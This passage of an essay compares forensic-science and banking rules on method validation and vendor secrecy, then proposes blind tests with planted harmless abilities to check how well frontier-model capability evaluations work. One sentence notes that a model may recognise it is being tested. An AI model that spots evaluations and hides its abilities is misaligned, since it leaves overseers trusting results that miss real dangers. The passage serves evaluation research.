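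The code is also stricter about failed tests. A method that misses the criteria the laboratory set in advance fails, and staff may not adjust it partway through a study and then continue that study. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. A laboratory that wants to try a validated method on live cases before routine use must say so in its reports.

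The English code also gives vendor secrecy less protection than the banking guidance does. Under the banking guidance, a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, and the bank should understand and test the product as well as it can. Commercial confidentiality does not override the duty to disclose under the English code, and refusing to disclose may prevent a method from being used. Laboratories therefore have good reason to agree on access to this information before they sign a contract.

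Developers of frontier models could borrow the forensic approach to single conclusions. When a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the reader needs to know how likely the tests were to find that ability if the model had it. Counting failures after release is a dangerous way to learn this when a single failure could be catastrophic. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Developers could instead plant harmless abilities in some models and have testers look for them without knowing which models have them, as alignment auditors do with hidden faults. If the testers found only 12 of 20 planted abilities, their failure to find a dangerous ability would be weak reassurance, and the developer could say so alongside its conclusion.
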